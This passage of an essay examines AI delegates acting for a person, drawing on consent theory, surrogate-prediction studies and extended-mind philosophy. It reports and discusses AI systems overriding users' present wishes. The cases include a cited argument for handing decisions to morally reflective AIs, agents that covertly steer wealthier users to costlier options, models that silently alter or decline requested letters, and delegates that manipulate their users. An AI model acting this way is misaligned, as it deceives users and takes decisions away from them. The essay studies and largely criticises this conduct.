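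Carlsmith allows that many idealised selves might still agree on some things. A delegate could therefore simulate reflection in several reasonable orders and rely on the result only when it is the same in each. Nearly every version of Ruth would refuse to pay a fraudster, but they disagree about the café, which is a good reason to leave the decision about the loan to her.

### Reflecting on what is right

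An AI could also reflect on what is morally right instead of what Ruth would want. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest essay published in June by the research group Forethought, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that people should eventually give AIs most high-stakes decisions. The AIs would have to be aligned, intelligent, coherent, good at philosophy and willing to revise their values, and people would first test them on less important decisions. Bentham's Bulldog expects such AIs to be more virtuous than people and to make better decisions faster.

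These AIs would follow the moral truth if there is one. If there isn't, they would look for a compromise among the views people would hold after ideal reflection. Suppose half of humanity would come to judge a population by its total welfare, 30% would care only about how actions affect particular people, and the other 20% would value a new life only if it went well enough. The AIs would decide as if these groups held seats in a parliament in proportion to their size.

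A personal delegate that reflects as Ruth would differs from a morally reflective AI. If she would still want to leave her savings to her son after any amount of thought, her delegate would leave them to him. A morally reflective AI might conclude that the money should go toward reducing the suffering of wild animals, one of the causes Bentham's Bulldog thinks people neglect. If there were no moral truth, Ruth's views would have a tiny share of the seats in the imagined parliament, whereas her delegate would consider only her views.

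Bentham's Bulldog argues that the two kinds of reflection would reach the same conclusions if there are moral truths, because people's idealised selves would care about them. But Ruth could care about wild animals and still put her son first. She might also want an AI to persuade her before it gives her money away. Bentham's Bulldog expects people to ignore much of the AIs' advice and to welcome the most radical advice least, since they have already made the changes they mind least. This is part of the case for letting the AIs decide, but it means the AIs would often have to act against what people want.

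The essay is mainly about questions such as how to use resources in space and how to treat digital minds, and it allows for a deal in which humans keep control of the solar system. Its argument is strongest when a decision affects huge numbers of others who have no say, and it gives much less support to overruling Ruth about a loan to her sister.

### Consent that nobody gave

Even if the delegate knows that Ruth would agree to something on reflection, she has not agreed to it. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, considers two reasons to think that hypothetical consent is worthless. First, people give permission by actually consenting, so hypothetical consent seems as useless as hypothetical water is to a thirsty person. Second, if Ruth would agree because the action is good for her, that benefit seems to justify the action without her hypothetical consent.

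Enoch answers the second objection with the example of two unconscious patients who need a blood transfusion and would benefit equally from it. One would have consented, but the other would have refused on religious grounds. Treating the second patient seems worse because she would have refused, even though the medical reasons for treating both are the same. Her doctor need not share her religion to respect that.

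Enoch answers the first objection by separating two concerns that consent can protect. Nonalienation means living in line with commitments one identifies with, and sovereignty means having the last word. If Enoch's daughter won't pass him the salt because she is worried about his health, she threatens none of his deep commitments. But whether to salt his dinner is his decision, whatever he would have decided under other conditions. Hypothetical consent can help with nonalienation, but it can never satisfy a demand for sovereignty.

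How deep a commitment goes also matters. Enoch describes another unconscious patient, who would have refused the transfusion only because he is afraid of needles. Enoch thinks doctors may treat him if the patient regards the fear as something to overcome and not as part of who he is. The religious patient is different, even if she would have given up her religion had she been fully rational.

Acting on reflective wishes faces a serious problem when more information would change a person's central commitments. Railton's and Yudkowsky's methods could give a person enough information to end a faith they live by, whereas Enoch wants others to respect the commitments the person actually has. Suppose Ruth gives a tenth of her pay to her church but would stop if she knew everything historians know about its origins. If her faith is central to who she is, her delegate can't treat the better-informed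 Ruth's decision as permission to cancel the gifts.

People can also care about being asked. Enoch mentions the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil's example of a colleague who would gladly lend you a book if you asked, but would resent your taking it without asking. Ruth might feel the same about lending money to her sister. An adviser of Railton's kind could therefore recommend that the delegate ask her first.

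Hypothetical consent therefore carries most weight when Ruth can't answer, the decision can't wait, and the action fits her existing commitments. It may be the best guide available if she is unconscious in hospital, as it was for Sen's patient, but the delegate can usually wait if she is in a meeting until four o'clock.

### Berlin's warning about the "real" self

In "Two Concepts of Liberty" (1958), Isaiah Berlin warned that people can use the idea of a wiser self to justify coercion. They divide a person into a rational "real" self and an impulsive lower self, claim to know what the real self wants, force the actual person to do it, and call the result freedom. Berlin accepted that coercing people for their own good is sometimes justified. He objected to the further claim that this isn't coercion because their real selves agreed, which he called a "monstrous impersonation".

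Berlin had political leaders and movements in mind, but his objection also applies to a loyal delegate, even though it would know Ruth far better than any government knows its citizens. Even a perfect prediction would not make the delegate's decision hers. If it blocked the loan and recorded this as Ruth's decision, the record would be false, even if she agreed a week later. Enoch makes a similar point about a composer who insists that an apparent mistake in her score is deliberate. Someone might correct it out of respect for her deeper commitments, but could not plausibly claim to be respecting her sovereignty.

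Ruth also cannot ask her reflective self whether the delegate has reported its wishes accurately. A dishonest delegate, or the company behind it, could therefore claim that her reflective self wants almost anything.

Yudkowsky shares some of this concern. He would not believe a politician who claimed to follow Fred's volition while Fred protested. In a later post, *What I Think, If Not Why*, he writes that his most painful memories are of people who "thought they knew better than me" and acted on his behalf.

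### When Ruth disagrees with her reflective self

A friend who knows Fred's volition still has to choose how to help him. Yudkowsky points out that the friend could advise Fred to ask for box B, hand it to him, destroy box A with a flamethrower, secretly move the diamond into box A, or let him learn from his mistake. A delegate likewise needs a rule for when what Ruth wants now conflicts with what she would want after reflection. It could obey her present wish, advise her and then obey, or override her.

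| Conflict | Obey | Advise, then obey | Override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth is about to pay a fraudster who is posing as her sister | She loses the money | She cancels the payment, if the delegate reaches her in time | The delegate stops the payment, and she is probably grateful |
| Ruth refuses the café loan, and different orders of reflection disagree | Her refusal stands | She hears about the hidden losses and about her own reasons for distrust, then decides | The delegate imposes the result of whichever order it used |
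| Ruth gives to her church but would stop if fully informed | The gifts continue | She hears the evidence and may keep giving | The delegate ends the gifts against a commitment she lives by |

Taylor argues in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance* that neither ignorance nor false beliefs make a person's decisions less autonomous, which gives some support to simple obedience. On this view, paying the fraudster would be fully Ruth's own decision. But she wanted to send money to her sister, just as Fred wanted a diamond and not an empty box, so a delegate that knew about the fraud and said nothing would be a poor helper.

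Bentham's Bulldog argues that giving a complete amateur a veto over the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves would only make them worse. That argument would favour overriding Ruth. But Carlsen and the amateur agree about what counts as winning, whereas Ruth's own wishes help determine what counts as a good result for her. If the versions of her that reflection might produce disagree about the loan, there may be no better choice for her to veto.

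The analogy works better when the delegate knows a plain fact that Ruth doesn't. Enoch describes a bystander who sees someone about to step onto an unsafe bridge but can't warn them, because the two share no language and the interpreter has not arrived. Enoch thinks the bystander may be allowed to hold the person back, because the person would change their plans if they knew about the danger. Similarly, a delegate could delay the payment to the fraudster while it tried to reach Ruth. Once she understands the warning, the delegate can no longer justify the delay by what she would want if she knew.

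For most other conflicts, the best of these rules is for the delegate to advise Ruth and then obey her. Its advice can correct her mistakes, and she still makes the decision. The rule also fits Yudkowsky's view of friendship, in which "I've heard the argument and I still disagree" settles the matter. But a delegate that could predict which words would change her mind might persuade her every time. It would never have to disobey her, yet she would have little more influence on the result than if it had overridden her. The rule therefore protects her only if the delegate advises her honestly and stops when she has heard enough.

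Yudkowsky doubts that the rule for friends also suits a very powerful helper. He does not think a genie would help Fred by explaining why a wish was dangerous and then granting it anyway. A friend who gives up arguing stops interfering, but the genie carries out the wish. Ruth's delegate could refuse to send her savings to a man she had met online but leave her free to send them herself. That would be less intrusive than blocking the payment, provided she still knew how to make it without the delegate.

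## How well a person's wishes can be predicted

Whether a delegate obeys Ruth, advises her or overrides her, it needs to know what she wants. Doctors and families have long faced this problem with patients who can't speak for themselves. A relative often has to make the choice the patient would have made, a standard called substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates the factual question of what the patient would have decided from the moral claim that others should act on the answer. A correct prediction wouldn't settle the moral claim, as Ruth's gifts to her church showed, but researchers can at least measure how often predictions are correct.

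### Relatives who choose for patients

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz et al., 2006) combined 16 studies of 2,595 patients, each paired with the surrogate who would decide for them. Patients said which treatments they would want in imagined situations, such as a long coma after a stroke, and surrogates separately predicted their answers. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment with them beforehand.

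*Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* adds that surrogates in these studies correctly predicted patients' treatment wishes 79% of the time for their current state of health, but only 58% of the time for a scenario in which they had dementia. Conversation may help more than the 2006 review suggests. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists two small studies in which surrogates predicted more accurately after hearing patients discuss their wishes or values. Some errors also come from surrogates' own attitudes. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that surrogates tried to follow their partner's wishes but couldn't entirely put their own aside.

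Accuracy percentages can make a predictor look better than it is. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, surrogates correctly predicted 96% of patients' answers about a clot-dissolving drug. But 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who said yes for everyone would have been right more often. Kappa was only 0.18, where 0 means agreement is no better than chance and 1 means it is perfect.

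### Predictors for patients

Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, tested a simple rule for predicting whether patients would want life-saving treatment. The rule predicts that everyone wants treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and that nobody wants it otherwise. It used only the prognosis and was right in 78.5% of cases. Surrogates who had known the patients for years were right in 78.4% of the same cases. These cases were probably easier to predict than average.

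*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes how Annette Rid and David Wendler turned this idea into a formal proposal in 2014. Their patient preference predictor would estimate a patient's wishes from those of people similar in characteristics such as age, religion and education. Critics objected that treatment should depend on a patient's own values, not on what similar people want. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) therefore proposed a personalised version, or P4, a language model trained further on material such as the patient's own social media posts.

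*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* rejects this version too, but a model might infer Ruth's wishes from many remarks that don't mention treatment. It would be unnecessary if she had written that she never wanted to live on a ventilator, because her doctors could read that themselves. If she had written only about buses and football, the model would be unhelpful because it would have little evidence of her wishes. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* stresses that a patient's wishes matter most when no treatment is clearly best medically. In those cases, the answer most people give is also likely to be a poorer guide.

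In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported using these predictors, but many wanted to decide how much the prediction should count. The study also reported fears that hospitals would use predictors to refuse expensive care. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* notes that research has yet to show whether AI predicts patients' wishes better or worse than surrogates do. It also cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their wishes unpredictably, which would limit the accuracy of any predictor.

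### AI models of particular people

Much more evidence exists on how well AI predicts survey answers. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants also filled in surveys and played games for money. A language model then used this material to predict how each person would answer new questions. The main test used the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

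People don't always repeat their own answers, so the researchers asked them the same questions again two weeks later. This allows for a normalised score:

normalised accuracy = share of answers the model gets right ÷ share of answers the person repeats

The last column below instead gives the model's progress from the most common answer towards the person's own consistency.

| Source of the prediction | Answers right | Normalised | Progress beyond the most common answer |
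|---|---|---|---|
| The most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| AI with demographic facts only | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| AI with the interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| AI with the interview and surveys | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

An earlier version of the study became known for its 85% score. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this score was normalised, and was not the share of answers the model got right. Normalising is reasonable, because a model shouldn't be penalised for failing to predict people's random changes of mind. But a method that treats everyone alike scores 75% on the same scale.

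A model's accuracy, measured as a share of the person's own consistency, can exceed 100%. Suppose Ruth would answer yes to a question on nine days out of ten. Her answers on two random days will agree 82% of the time, but a model that always predicts yes will be right 90% of the time. A very capable delegate could therefore predict her answers more reliably than she repeats them.

The model could predict wishes that Ruth had not stated outright. The interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten and some basis for inferring the answer to another four in ten, which is the kind of evidence a personalised patient predictor would need. Removing 80% of each interview reduced accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Ten years of records might therefore improve some predictions less than expected, although new kinds of evidence could still help, as the surveys did.

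The model was much worse at predicting what people did with real money. In five games about sharing and trust, its predictions were no more accurate than guessing the average choice for everyone, even when it had the interviews and surveys. Park and colleagues suggest that people's accounts of their values may not reveal how they respond to incentives. Ruth's delegate would also see what she spends and gives away, which should be better evidence.

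### Why digital twins get such different scores

A digital twin is an AI model built to answer questions as a particular person would. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia (2025) published 2,058 Americans' answers to 500 questions so that researchers could build twins of them. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that these twins were about 72% accurate, or 88% after normalising. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited Toubia's participants to take part in 19 new studies and compared them with their twins on 164 outcomes. The average correlation between people and their twins was only 0.20.

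Accuracy in these new studies was still 74.8%, because Peng and colleagues gave partial credit for near misses. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 83%. On the same measure, random answers scored 62.9%, while the model scored 73.4% with no information about the person and 74.6% with demographic facts. Adding hundreds of the person's other answers barely improved accuracy, though it did help the model rank people relative to one another.

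Correlations can also measure different things. Suppose Ruth and her neighbours all care a lot about honesty and hardly at all about golf. A model that gives everyone a 7 for honesty and a 1 for golf will match each person's pattern across the two questions, but its predictions won't show which neighbour cares more about golf. Peng and colleagues point out that the earlier interview study calculated correlations across questions for each person, while their own study calculated them across people for each question. Their method is the better test of whether a delegate can predict how Ruth differs from her neighbours.

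Accuracy also depends on the questions asked. Well-known experiments may appear in a model's training data, along with their results. Peng and colleagues' twins reproduced people's tendency to stick with a preselected option in a classic experiment, but not in a new one. Park and colleagues' newer simulations seem more specific to each person. With interviews and surveys, they matched the real person's answers 73% of the time and a generic simulation's answers 64% of the time, while Peng and colleagues' twins were closer to the generic model than to the person. A better model may explain the difference, but the General Social Survey also asks for the kinds of opinion that people had just described at length.

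### Stand-ins that meet strangers

Predicting Ruth's opinion of a person she has never met is harder than predicting her answer to a survey. In *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) used recorded video calls between strangers, who had rated afterwards how much they liked each other. They built an AI twin of each of 710 people from that person's other calls, then had the twins talk in 355 pairs matching the real ones. An AI model's ratings of the twins' conversations correlated at 0.28 with how much the real pairs liked each other, compared with 0.32 when the model read the real conversations.

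However, the twins judged poorly on their owners' behalf. When one person in a pair had liked the other more, the twins' ratings identified which one only 53–54% of the time. Giving a twin its owner's past ratings mostly made it copy them. A small statistical model trained on other people's calls combined the evidence better. Ye and colleagues had only one to three past ratings per person, so a delegate with years of evidence about Ruth's friendships could do much better.

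Liang (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Clones*, proves that searching through more AI clones of people can't make up for the clones' errors. In the model, each personality is a point in a space with k dimensions, one for each attribute. Suppose Ruth wants a partner. She is at the centre of a ball of radius 1, other people are at random points inside it, and she prefers whoever is closest. When she meets someone in person, she can tell exactly how close they are. An AI clone is at the person's true position plus a random error, and a dating platform picks the candidate whose clone is closest to Ruth's clone.

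Two clones can match perfectly because their errors happen to cancel out. However many clones the platform searches, some finite number of meetings in person will therefore give Ruth a better result on average. With one attribute and small errors, that number could be 17. With enough attributes, it is two. The average distance to a random person is k/(k + 1), and choosing the better of two people reduces it by

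k / [(2k + 1)(k + 1)]

As k grows, the platform's advantage over a random choice shrinks even faster than this. In Liang's simulation with 10,000 candidates, two meetings beat the platform once there were about 150 attributes.

The second meeting helps very little, though. With 150 attributes, it reduces the average distance only from 0.993 to 0.990, so Ruth still ends up with someone very unlike her. The theorem also assumes that all the attributes matter equally, that none helps to predict the others, and that she never misjudges anyone she meets. Strange Loop Canon's *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons* describes an experiment in which people's choices became unstable when they had to rank many jobs, while an AI that had read a few paragraphs about their tastes did better. Liang also shows that, for any fixed number of attributes, the best match on an unlimited platform becomes nearly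 perfect as the clones' errors approach zero. The result is a good reason to distrust a huge search by crude clones, but it doesn't rule out better matches from a delegate that knows Ruth and the candidates very well.

### When a prediction overrides a request

Predictions can also lead an agent away from what its user asks for. Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Et Tu, Brute?*, ran 325,000 trials in which 13 AI agents recommended flights, health insurance or doctoral programmes to 32 invented users. The users made identical requests, such as "I have a meeting in Chicago", and the agents chose from the same options at the same prices. Only the users' profiles and emails differed. Eight agents systematically recommended more expensive options to wealthier users. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest effect, with average gaps of $198 for flights and $284 a month for insurance.

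Recommending more expensive flights to wealthier users could be good service if they prefer comfortable seats, but an experiment with invented users can't show whether they do. The practice is much harder to defend when the user asks for the cheapest flight. In that case, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor ones. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the gap shrank to about $20. The agents rarely disclosed that they had weighed anything besides cost.

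Setting a maximum price in dollars nearly removed the gap for most of the capable agents, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. So Ruth might be safer with a standing instruction to spend at most $150 than with one to find something cheap. Hiding financial information also removed most of the gap, but hiding employment details increased GPT-5.5's gap for insurance by 40%. The experiment used single requests and users who were clearly rich or poor, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary use. But larger models were not reliably better, so greater capability alone may not solve the problem.

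An agent can also hold people to what they used to want. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) had six models discuss with a simulated executive whether removing an employee had been right. After ten rounds, the executive chose a course that went against the discussion and asked the model for a letter or announcement to carry it out. GPT-5.5 wrote one in all 45 trials, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only four. DeepSeek V4-Pro wrote 44 but made unrequested changes to 29 of them, mostly adding apologies or conciliatory language. When Yang gave five of the models the same requests without the earlier discussion, they carried out every one.

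Yang then ran an experiment in which 360 people promoted an imaginary investment with a scripted AI assistant, withdrew from it and asked the assistant for a cancellation letter. For 60 of them, the assistant wrote a letter that only suspended the investment and didn't tell them about the change. Forty-five, or 75%, sent it. Eleven of those 45 still said afterwards that they wanted to cancel. People who received the altered letter didn't think the assistant had questioned their decision any more than people who received the correct one did.

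The other 34 said they now preferred to suspend the investment. The assistant may have predicted their wishes correctly, or its letter may have changed their minds. Even among people whose assistant simply wrote the cancellation letter, 43% came to prefer suspension. The investment was imaginary and the study had led everyone to withdraw, so real decisions may be firmer. Still, people can want something different an hour after making a request.

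### Three things to predict

A delegate could be trying to predict any of three things, and success at one does not guarantee success at the others.

| Target | A question about Ruth | What could show that the prediction was right |
|---|---|---|
| Next choice | Will she accept this mortgage tonight? | What she does |
| Settled preference | Does she prefer fixed payments? | Her choices and answers over many months |
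| Reflective wish | Which mortgage would she want after full information and careful thought? | Nothing that anyone can observe |

If Ruth approves anything that arrives after eleven at night, a delegate can predict her next choice perfectly by sending proposals at midnight, while learning little about which mortgage she prefers. A delegate that relies on her settled preference avoids this mistake, but it may treat a real change of mind as a lapse, as some models in Yang's experiment did.

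Nobody can check a prediction of Ruth's reflective wish against the wish itself, because she will never have full information or unlimited time to think. Medical studies have a milder form of this problem. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler note that nobody can find out what patients want while they are incapacitated, so researchers use the answers people give beforehand. No such answer exists for a reflective wish.

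A delegate's ability to predict what someone would choose after reflection can be partly tested. Before Ruth chooses a pension fund, her delegate could make a sealed prediction of which one she would pick after learning more. An independent adviser could then explain the funds and give her a week to think. If the delegate repeatedly predicted correctly how her choices changed, that would be evidence that it understood the effects of modest reflection. The delegate would have to stay out of the discussion, because it could otherwise steer her toward the fund it had predicted.

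Researchers could also give similar people the same facts in different orders. If the order changed their conclusions, a delegate that confidently predicted the one thing a person would want on reflection would be overconfident. Asking Ruth a year later whether she regrets a decision would reveal some mistakes, but the decision itself may have changed what she wants.

Agreement between delegates from different companies is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. Priyanshu and colleagues found that GPT, Gemini and Qwen models tended to recommend more expensive options to the same users, with correlations between 0.74 and 0.95, so several delegates could make the same mistake about Ruth. A delegate could also pass every check on pensions and mortgages and still be wrong about whether she would want her mother to move in. Surrogates were similarly less accurate in predicting patients' wishes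 about dementia than about their current health.

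## Whether a delegate can be part of the person it serves

Testing a delegate's predictions makes sense only if Ruth's wishes are separate from the delegate's record of them. Some philosophers doubt that the two are so clearly separate, because they think things outside the body can be part of a person's mind. If Ruth's delegate were part of her, she would have handed nothing over when it accepted the hospital job, just as she hands nothing over when she remembers a phone number. Berlin's complaint about people who claim to speak for someone's "real" self would also no longer apply, since nobody would be impersonating her, but the delegate's mistakes would be hers too.

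### Otto's notebook

*The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) begins with the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape in the imagination takes about a second. Rotating it on the screen takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to select the button, and players often press the button just to see whether the shape will fit. If a brain implant did the same job, most people would call it thinking. Clark and Chalmers conclude that the button is part of the player's thinking too. Their general rule, which philosophers call the parity principle, is that something in the world is part of a person's thinking if it does a job we would readily count as thinking had it happened in the head.

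Clark and Chalmers then apply the principle to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes everything he learns in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the address and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it, and they hold that Otto believed it before he opened the notebook.

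Clark and Chalmers reject the alternative explanation that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook. They argue that nobody explains Inga's walk by her belief that the address is in her memory, and Otto uses his notebook as automatically as Inga uses her memory. Adding a belief about the notebook therefore complicates the explanation without improving it.

Not everything that people look up counts as part of them. Otto's notebook is a good candidate because it has four features, and Ruth's delegate has only some of them.

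| Condition | Otto's notebook | Ruth's delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Constant availability | He always has it and rarely acts without consulting it | Meets the condition for money and appointments while the service is running |
| Easy access | He can find the address at once | Meets it for facts, but she may be unable to follow the reasons for its choices |
| Automatic trust | He accepts what it says without checking | Meets it only if she has stopped checking |
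| Past endorsement | The address is there because he once accepted it as true | Meets it for what she told the delegate or confirmed, but not for the delegate's own conclusions |

Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether past endorsement is necessary, because people may pick up some beliefs without ever consciously accepting them. Without that condition, Ruth's delegate would come much closer to qualifying as part of her. New Scientist reports that Clark worries about availability, because people who extend their minds into online services are vulnerable if those services fail.

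Clark and Chalmers suggest that a person's secretary or accountant might hold some of that person's beliefs. But the conditions apply to information that people consult before they act, as Otto nearly always does with his notebook. Ruth's delegate acts hundreds of times a day without consulting her.

### A causal aid or a part

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa accuse Clark of confusing what affects a mind with what belongs to it. They open with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. The nerves that make a muscle contract are closely coupled to it but are not part of it. However often Ruth consults her delegate and however much she trusts it, that alone would not make it part of her mind.

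They think one has to look at what goes on inside the object. They propose that thinking involves representations whose meaning doesn't depend on social convention, whereas the words in Otto's notebook mean what they do only because English speakers use them that way. They add that brains process information differently from DVD players, phones and other devices, which is why brains could understand language and recognise faces in varied conditions while those devices could not.

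AI systems now do both, so this example no longer separates brains from machines. Adams and Aizawa could still say that AI does these things by different means. But even if the delegate thinks, Ruth may not be the one thinking. A notebook has no thoughts of its own, so if it is part of anyone's mind, it is part of Otto's. But a delegate looks more like a second thinker the more its inner workings resemble thought.

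In *Cognitive Spread*, Adams and Maher deny that the main argument for extended minds makes the mistake that Adams and Aizawa describe, but they add that thinking spreads across a person and a tool only if the whole system takes responsibility for what it means. Suppose the delegate promises a neighbour that Ruth will support the roof repairs. If Ruth treats the promise as her own and corrects it when it is wrong, she and the delegate come closer to meeting this condition than if she says the software must have misunderstood.

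### Supports that others can tamper with

The philosopher Kim Sterelny objects that notebooks and maps exist in a shared world, where other people may want to deceive us. The parts of a brain evolved to cooperate, so a brain has less need to check its own signals. In *Memento's Revenge*, Clark replies that people often trust what they see with just as little checking, which is why stage magic works. He adds that if Otto suspected somebody was altering his notebook and started checking it, the notebook would stop being part of his mind.

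This reply creates a problem for the extended mind thesis. Parsell (2005), in *The cognitive cost of extending an evolutionary mind into the environment*, points out that checking keeps an outside resource reliable but also seems to end automatic trust. Parsell suggests that the checking could happen without effort, either in mental processes that need no attention or in the environment. For instance, Ruth could hire an independent service to audit her delegate and then trust the delegate automatically. But she would still need a reason to trust the auditor, and the company behind the delegate would have a reason to learn what the auditor looks for.

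Private resources such as Otto's notebook, which has only one reader, may be especially exposed to manipulation. Spurrett's *The Extended Cuckoo* discusses Sterelny's later view that shared resources such as subway maps are fairly safe, because many people use them and altering them all to mislead one passenger would take too much effort. Spurrett adds that a ship at sea may also depend on a single chart, so wreckers could lure it onto the rocks with a chart that is accurate everywhere else. Companies can also test new versions of a product on some of its users and keep whatever works on them. Ruth's delegate combines these dangers, since nobody else sees the summaries it writes for her and its supplier can change them at any time. If it misled her only about pension fees, its accuracy about everything else would make her less likely to notice.

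### A helper that acts while its principal sleeps

The parity principle itself counts against treating a delegate as part of Ruth. Suppose surgeons put the delegate in her head. One night while she is asleep, it compares her job with one at a hospital she has never heard of, negotiates a salary and accepts the job by email. Most people would probably say that something in her head had decided for her, not that Ruth had decided to change jobs. Being inside the skull doesn't make a process part of a person's will, so doing the same work outside the skull can't either.

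A defender could answer that much ordinary thinking is unconscious. People sometimes go to bed with a problem and wake up with the solution. But Ruth can reject a solution she wakes up with before she acts on it. She can't do this with the delegate's decision, because the delegate has already signed the contract.

Clark and Chalmers' argument from simple explanations also fails here. We can explain why Ruth drives to the depot by her wish to go to work and her belief about where the depot is, even if the delegate stores the address. But an explanation of how she came to work for the hospital would be false if it left out what the delegate predicted, which offers it rejected and what its developers trained it to do.

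In *AI Extenders*, Hernández-Orallo and Vold make a similar distinction. They define a cognitive extender as something outside the body that is coupled to a person and enables or improves their thinking, with the benefit disappearing when the extender is taken away. If the person has meanwhile lost the unaided skill, taking it away leaves them less capable than they were before they had it. They write A[E] for person A extended by tool E, A + E for a collaboration between the two, and A ← E for a person whom the system replaces.

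Someone who uploads a whole novel to translation software and collects the finished translation has outsourced the work. But someone who translates alongside the software, giving it the easy sentences and fixing its mistakes, is using it as an extender, and may do better than either could alone. Hernández-Orallo and Vold say that the tool's lack of autonomy is crucial, because otherwise the person and the tool would be collaborating. By this standard, Ruth's delegate could extend her while it suggests wording for a letter she is writing, then replace her an hour later when it answers the reply.

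### Memory, decisions and the self

The case for extension is strongest for memory. If Ruth told her delegate in May that she had promised to attend a meeting at her son's school, the delegate's record of that promise is much like an entry in Otto's notebook. Its record of six years of bargains with her neighbours is different, because she never knew about most of them. She can look them up, but few people would say that she already has a correct belief about the height of Mount Everest just because she can look that up too.

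A further argument is needed to show that a device can extend a person's decisions. *AI as IA* (2025) considers Theodore, who relies on an AI adviser for moral and practical reasoning. One might say that the adviser's reasoning is authentically his if the adviser is part of his mind. But Otto's notebook only supplies a fact after he has decided to see the exhibition. The original example does not cover a notebook that also decides he should go.

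Some work with AI falls between these cases. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) introduces the term "midtention" for when an AI system contributes partway through a creative act, such as drawing or writing, so that the result is neither fully intended from the start nor just the output of a tool. Ruth may begin a letter to her sister without knowing exactly what she wants to say, then recognise one of the delegate's sentences as what she meant. She may be right, or the sentence may have given her a feeling she didn't have before. Either way, the letter can be hers if she would have rejected a sentence that didn't fit.

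Clark and Chalmers go further and suggest that the self can extend as well, because people's stored beliefs are part of who they are. On this view, Otto himself is partly in his notebook. This seems plausible for someone who could not manage without it. But if Otto's nurse borrowed the notebook and followed its directions to the museum, Otto would not have visited the museum. A delegate could likewise store much of Ruth's past without its actions being hers.

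### Automatic trust and the rubber stamp

Automatic trust is one of Clark and Chalmers' conditions for a tool to count as part of a person's mind, but it is also a sign that the person is rubber-stamping what the tool proposes. Suppose Ruth reads every proposal from her delegate and rejects a third of them, while her neighbour approves everything unread. By these conditions, the neighbour's delegate is more plausibly part of its principal than Ruth's is. The people in Anthropic's trial who approved dangerous commands would also have been closer to extending their minds than the few who stopped such commands.

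*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) accepts part of this result. It argues that people should not automatically trust language models' output, so a model used well is "consulted, not extended". It favors the idea of AI extenders, which doesn't require automatic trust. This idea solves the problem for a model that responds only when asked, but not for a delegate that acts on its own.

Automatic trust is reasonable for facts that Ruth has already accepted, but it is a poor test of whether a decision is hers. A defender can point out that Inga doesn't check her memory either, and nobody calls her a rubber stamp. But Inga relies on her memory for where the museum is, not for whether to go. People don't automatically trust even their own impulses. If Ruth craves a cigarette, she may refuse to act on the craving even though it comes from inside her head. Frankfurt's addict shows that a person can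 act on a desire that is part of her without endorsing the action.

According to *Doom Researching* (2026), Clark accepts in a 2025 article on generative AI that such systems can in principle be part of a person's thinking, but he calls for "extended cognitive hygiene", the critical habits that keep outside help from degrading a person's own abilities. Downes quotes an interview in which Clark says he expects people to get used to extending their minds with "more personalized A.I." Critical habits would make Ruth's use of her delegate safer, but if they involve questioning what it says, they also weaken the case for calling it part of her.

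The same tension appears in *AI as Part of Self*, where Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) argue that safety should come from designing the person and the AI as one system in which each regulates the other. They warn against "cognitive surrender", in which people hand over judgement without reflection, and want people to keep responsibility for goals and for decisions that depend on values. They also want AI systems to justify their answers, signal uncertainty and draw on varied sources. These demands are sensible, but one would also make them of an outside adviser, whereas Ruth uses her own memory without first checking its sources.

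### Whether the decision feels like one's own

People's sense of ownership can be wrong in both directions about whether a delegate's decision is theirs. The data analysts who mostly followed their agent's leaning often felt that the recommendation was their own, while some people disowned messages that Claude had written for them and that they had chosen to send.

How people think of the system may affect how much they feel in charge. *Generative Confidants* (2026) warns that people who see an AI system as an agent may come to believe they are acting on its decisions rather than on their own interpretation of a conversation. The paper suggests this as a subject for research and does not test it. If it is right, a company could make people feel more in charge by presenting its delegate as a tool, without giving them any more to decide.

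An experiment could test whether people's sense of owning a decision reflects how much of it they made. Researchers could vary how much of the decision a delegate makes, describe the delegate to some participants as a tool and to others as an agent, and ask all of them whose decision it was. If their answers depended more on the description than on the delegate's actual contribution, feeling ownership of a decision would be weak evidence of agency.

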